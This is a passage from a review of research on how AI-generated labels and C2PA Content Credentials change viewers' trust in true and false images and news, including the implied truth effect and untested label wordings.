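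All of the pictures in that experiment were misleading, so it couldn't measure lost trust in true content. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found such a loss, as did *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, whose participants also became less willing to share true posts. A newspaper that labels an AI illustration may therefore make some readers doubt an accurate article. *Unspectacular Feed* cites research that attributes a similar distrust of headlines to readers' assumption that AI did all the work.

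The loss of perceived accuracy from an AI label may shrink as people get used to AI. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment with a random sample of British adults, which is more representative than the volunteer panels in most of these studies. An AI label made a news article seem less accurate, but the effect was smaller when the researchers had drawn people's attention to the use of AI beforehand.

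Labels don't seem to weaken political arguments. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found that people believed labels saying AI had written a policy message but were just as persuaded by it. This makes sense because an argument can be good whoever wrote it, whereas a news photograph is evidence only if a camera recorded the scene.

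The Debrief reports that in an experiment with more than 400 people, an AI label made scientific misinformation more credible and correct information less credible. The larger experiments on pictures found that labels reduced belief in false claims, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

### Content Credentials with gaps and errors

C2PA records give viewers more detail than an AI label, but people can misread them too. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) tested these records in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, before most platforms had begun to read them. Three of the five researchers worked for Adobe or the BBC, which both back the C2PA standard.

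The researchers showed 595 people in the US and UK a mock Twitter feed with nine images and videos. Participants rated their trust in each from 1 to 5, then rated it again with an added icon that opened a provenance record. About half saw only normal records. The others also saw some marked "incomplete", meaning someone had edited the file with a tool that doesn't support C2PA, or "invalid", meaning someone had tampered with the record.

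The records helped to expose fakes. When a record revealed that someone had combined several pictures into a deceptive one, trust fell by 0.65 to 0.75 points. But faulty records also damaged honest content:

- An incomplete record on a genuine news picture reduced trust by about half a point more than a normal record did.
- Honest content with an invalid record lost 1.14 points compared with the same content without a record.
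- Content with a normal record earned 0.08 points more trust if other posts in the feed had faulty records.

The last result resembles the implied truth effect, since the faulty records made the normal ones look better.

Feng and colleagues concluded that people confuse the reliability of a picture's provenance record with the truthfulness of the picture itself. This could hurt honest publishers, since resizing a photograph can invalidate its record. However, they tested each kind of fault on only one or two posts and didn't explain the terms to participants beforehand.

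*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* reports an experiment with 6,114 people from the audiences of six news outlets in the US, UK and Norway. Provenance labels made the pictures in article previews seem more transparent and credible, and increased trust in the source.

### Can better wording prevent false assurance?

Telling people that some content is unchecked doesn't seem to be enough. Participants in the 2019 headline experiment received that explanation but still preferred unstamped headlines, and more than a third misunderstood them. A reminder beside each post might work better than instructions at the start. No experiment on AI labels appears to have compared people with and without such a notice.

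There is better evidence for labelling authentic content. When Pennycook and colleagues added "TRUE" stamps, the implied truth effect disappeared and slightly reversed, and only 16.0% of participants thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. But participants also would have shared only 35.2% of the true headlines without a stamp, compared with 40.9% when there were no stamps at all.

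That drawback could be much greater for photographs, since so few of them have a C2PA record. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label but have not yet tested it. The label would also need careful wording, because participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study already believed false claims too readily when they came with a human-made picture.

A third option is to write "origin unknown" on everything without a mark, so that viewers don't have to interpret a missing label. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI labels. The closest evidence comes from Feng and colleagues' experiment, in which an "incomplete" record made people distrust a genuine news picture. "Origin unknown" might make people distrust most real photographs, at least until they got used to it.

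Adding detail to AI labels may not help much. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, found that 105 participants thought detailed labels were more transparent but engaged with posts no differently. Explaining why a publisher used AI may be more useful. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study in which people responded better to AI news pictures when the publisher said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had used AI to save money. They still trusted the publisher less than if it had used a photograph.

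C2PA advises designers to give viewers information about a file's history and let them draw their own conclusions. Feng and colleagues followed an earlier version of this guidance, and some of their participants asked for a quicker way to tell whether a post was credible. A short verdict is easier to use while scrolling, but viewers can also misread it more easily.

The wording of detector results also seems untested. Many people may read "no mark found" as "not AI". Researchers could test this by showing different groups "Not AI", "No AI mark found" or "No AI mark found; many AI pictures have none", and asking how likely the picture is to be real. They could compare the answers with the correct probability for the pictures used. Until someone does this, the longest version is probably the safest, because it warns against the most likely mistake.

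### Missing evidence from real platforms

Nearly all of these results come from surveys and mock feeds in which people stop to judge every post. Someone scrolling through a real feed may not notice a label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a similar AI-generated picture. Many participants later thought the real photograph was AI-generated, and labels did little to correct such mistakes. People who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even if the picture was real.

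The samples are also unrepresentative. In the German study, the average participant was 31 and only four of the 877 were 65 or older. Most participants were skilled internet users. Older and less experienced users may depend more on labels, or be less likely to notice them.

No published study appears to have randomly varied AI labels on a live platform and measured trust in unlabelled posts. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues complained that Facebook released little of its data and made it extremely difficult for academics to run studies there. A platform could run the experiment by hiding AI labels from a small random group of users for a few weeks, then comparing how often these users and everyone else shared unlabelled posts that later turned out to be fake. It could also ask some users whether they thought particular unlabelled pictures were real, because people sometimes share a picture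 without believing it.
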